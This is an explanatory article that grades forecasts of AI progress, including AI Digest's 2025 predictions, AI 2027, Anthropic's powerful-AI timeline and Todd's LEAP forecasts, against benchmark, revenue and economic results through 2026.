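Forecasts for a single year have done better. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began collecting predictions for 2025. It received answers from 421 people. Most were fairly junior and worried about AI, and half of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
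|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
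| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. This is impressive, though the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because about two thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

Forecasters badly underestimated revenue. Their starting figure was out of date, since the companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, so even a forecaster who knew the correct figure and expected it to triple, to about $19 billion, would have guessed too low.

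The forecasters also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many of them had thought that AI would struggle to invent new threats and wouldn't be much use to beginners. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for AI acting on its own would do the same, and both ratings rose.

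The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, provides another long record of year-ahead forecasts, which it grades a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. How good this 48% hit rate is depends on how bold the predictions were. If the forecasters had given each one about a 50% chance, they would be almost perfectly calibrated.

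### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most long-range forecasts because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in its own scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than the scenario's leading company did. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

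In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so their estimate was about a year later than that.

The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. They also found an error in one of their graphs. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace in the published graph, but slightly ahead of the pace their model implied.

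In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 70 to 90% of the scenario's. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, they calculated that AI was speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues are grading their own forecast, and the November figure depends on METR's estimate. Still, very few forecasts from early 2025 have stayed this close to events.

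### What company leaders promised

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September of that year. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concludes that this didn't happen on time. It also finds the share of code written by AI a poor measure, because AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's code by then, yet employees reported working only 20 to 40% faster.

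In a March 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance and proposed testing the forecast early against intermediate milestones. AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September, and do virtually all research engineering by December.

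Estimates of progress on these steps differ. Anthropic's employees reported an average coding speedup of about four times in April 2026, well ahead of the schedule, but Daniel Kokotajlo estimated only two times in August, well behind it. Anthropic's deadline hasn't passed, and Redwood Research suggested waiting until July 2027 before declaring the prediction false. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, Anthropic's prediction may have been about a year too early, a much smaller error than that of the researchers who expected a mathematical breakthrough in 2054.

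Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks that forecast as still open. It marks his expectation that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead as wrong, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. AI revenue was also well short of what he had outlined.

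### Who came closest?

In October 2026 Todd compared all these groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

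Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he made formal forecasts for LEAP that August. The table compares some of his forecasts with those of others.

| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32% | 94% by September |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May |
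| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion, Todd $225 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd judges three of his five LEAP forecasts to be within the range he gave and the other two to be much too slow. His revenue forecast may prove too high. He has an interest in showing that critics who accused him of believing company hype were wrong, but he published the forecasts in advance and admits the misses. The ranking of the other groups is also consistent with the tournament, in which experts gave higher probabilities to AI advances than superforecasters did.

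He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go from 10% to 20% in a similar step than from 10% to 12%.

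### Why nobody can score the main forecast yet

The forecasts checked so far are all about milestones short of human-level AI. A forecast of HLMI by 2047 can't be shown wrong before 2047 unless HLMI arrives much sooner, and even then, 2047 was only the year by which forecasters gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving.

The years that have passed so far are very weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Suppose that in 2016 one forecaster gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and another gave it 1%. It hasn't arrived. The first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favors the second by a factor of only 1.1. It would favor the second by a factor of almost ten over someone who had been 90% sure of HLMI by 2026. Until HLMI exists, the evidence can count heavily only against very confident forecasts of early arrival, and it can't count against forecasts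 of late arrival at all. This is one reason AI forecasts have a reputation for being too early.

People also disagree about whether human-level AI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called the release the start of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test, and both lead companies that gain from the claim.

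If they are right, the median date in every survey since 2005 was too late. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, which range from Turing's conversation game to making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and holding down ordinary jobs. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten difficult tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society found that no test is generally accepted and that some have not been tried on Astra. It is linked to the AGI conferences whose attendees answered several of the early polls.

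Astra's results on the other tests were mixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Astra also scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

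Those last scores make it hard to call Astra AGI by LEAP's definition, let alone HLMI. The AGI Society also points out that a different, more capable OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Combining the best results from several systems doesn't show that any one of them is general.

### Do good benchmark forecasters know when AGI will come?

The AI Digest survey gives little reason to think that people who predict next year's scores well are also better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Participants who expected it by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

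Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, thought that AI that did well on these tests would be close to automating research. Ege Erdil, who expected AGI to take several decades, thought the tests left out much of what matters, so high scores in 2025 were compatible with both views. The AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that year. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks about as accurately, so that argument is not convincing as it stands.

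Forecasters who do well one year may not do well the next. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 participants, but by February 2026 she had already found that her forecast of time horizons for 2026 was much too low.

In the 2023 ESPAI, the forecast date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem was about three years later than the date for HLMI. AI has now solved such a problem, but machines still can't do every job. Researchers misjudged how hard mathematics was for AI compared with other human work, so their error of almost three decades on mathematics doesn't mean that their dates for HLMI are also three decades too late.

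### Slow effects on the economy

Todd and most other forecasters predicted no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and he reports that there haven't been any. In his March 2025 article he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". This was a safer forecast than the ones about benchmarks, since whole economies seldom change much in a year or two.

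AI has spread at work somewhat faster than expected. Most LEAP participants thought it would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The median expert expects it to assist with 18% of work hours in the United States by 2030. AI may also be starting to affect hiring. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% in late 2025. Some panelists attributed the drop to AI and others to the economy.

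Benchmark scores may improve sooner than AI's economic effects appear because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In RE-Bench, for example, an AI gets quick, clear feedback and works on one problem at a time, while a researcher at an AI company must handle millions of lines of code and many experiments at once. Forecasters also have much better records of test scores than of AI's use in offices, which makes the scores easier to extrapolate.

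Revenue is an exception to this pattern of useful work lagging behind, because customers have paid for AI much sooner than most forecasters expected. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is only about a third of one percent of US GDP. AI companies can grow faster than almost anyone predicted for some time before their growth has much effect on national statistics.
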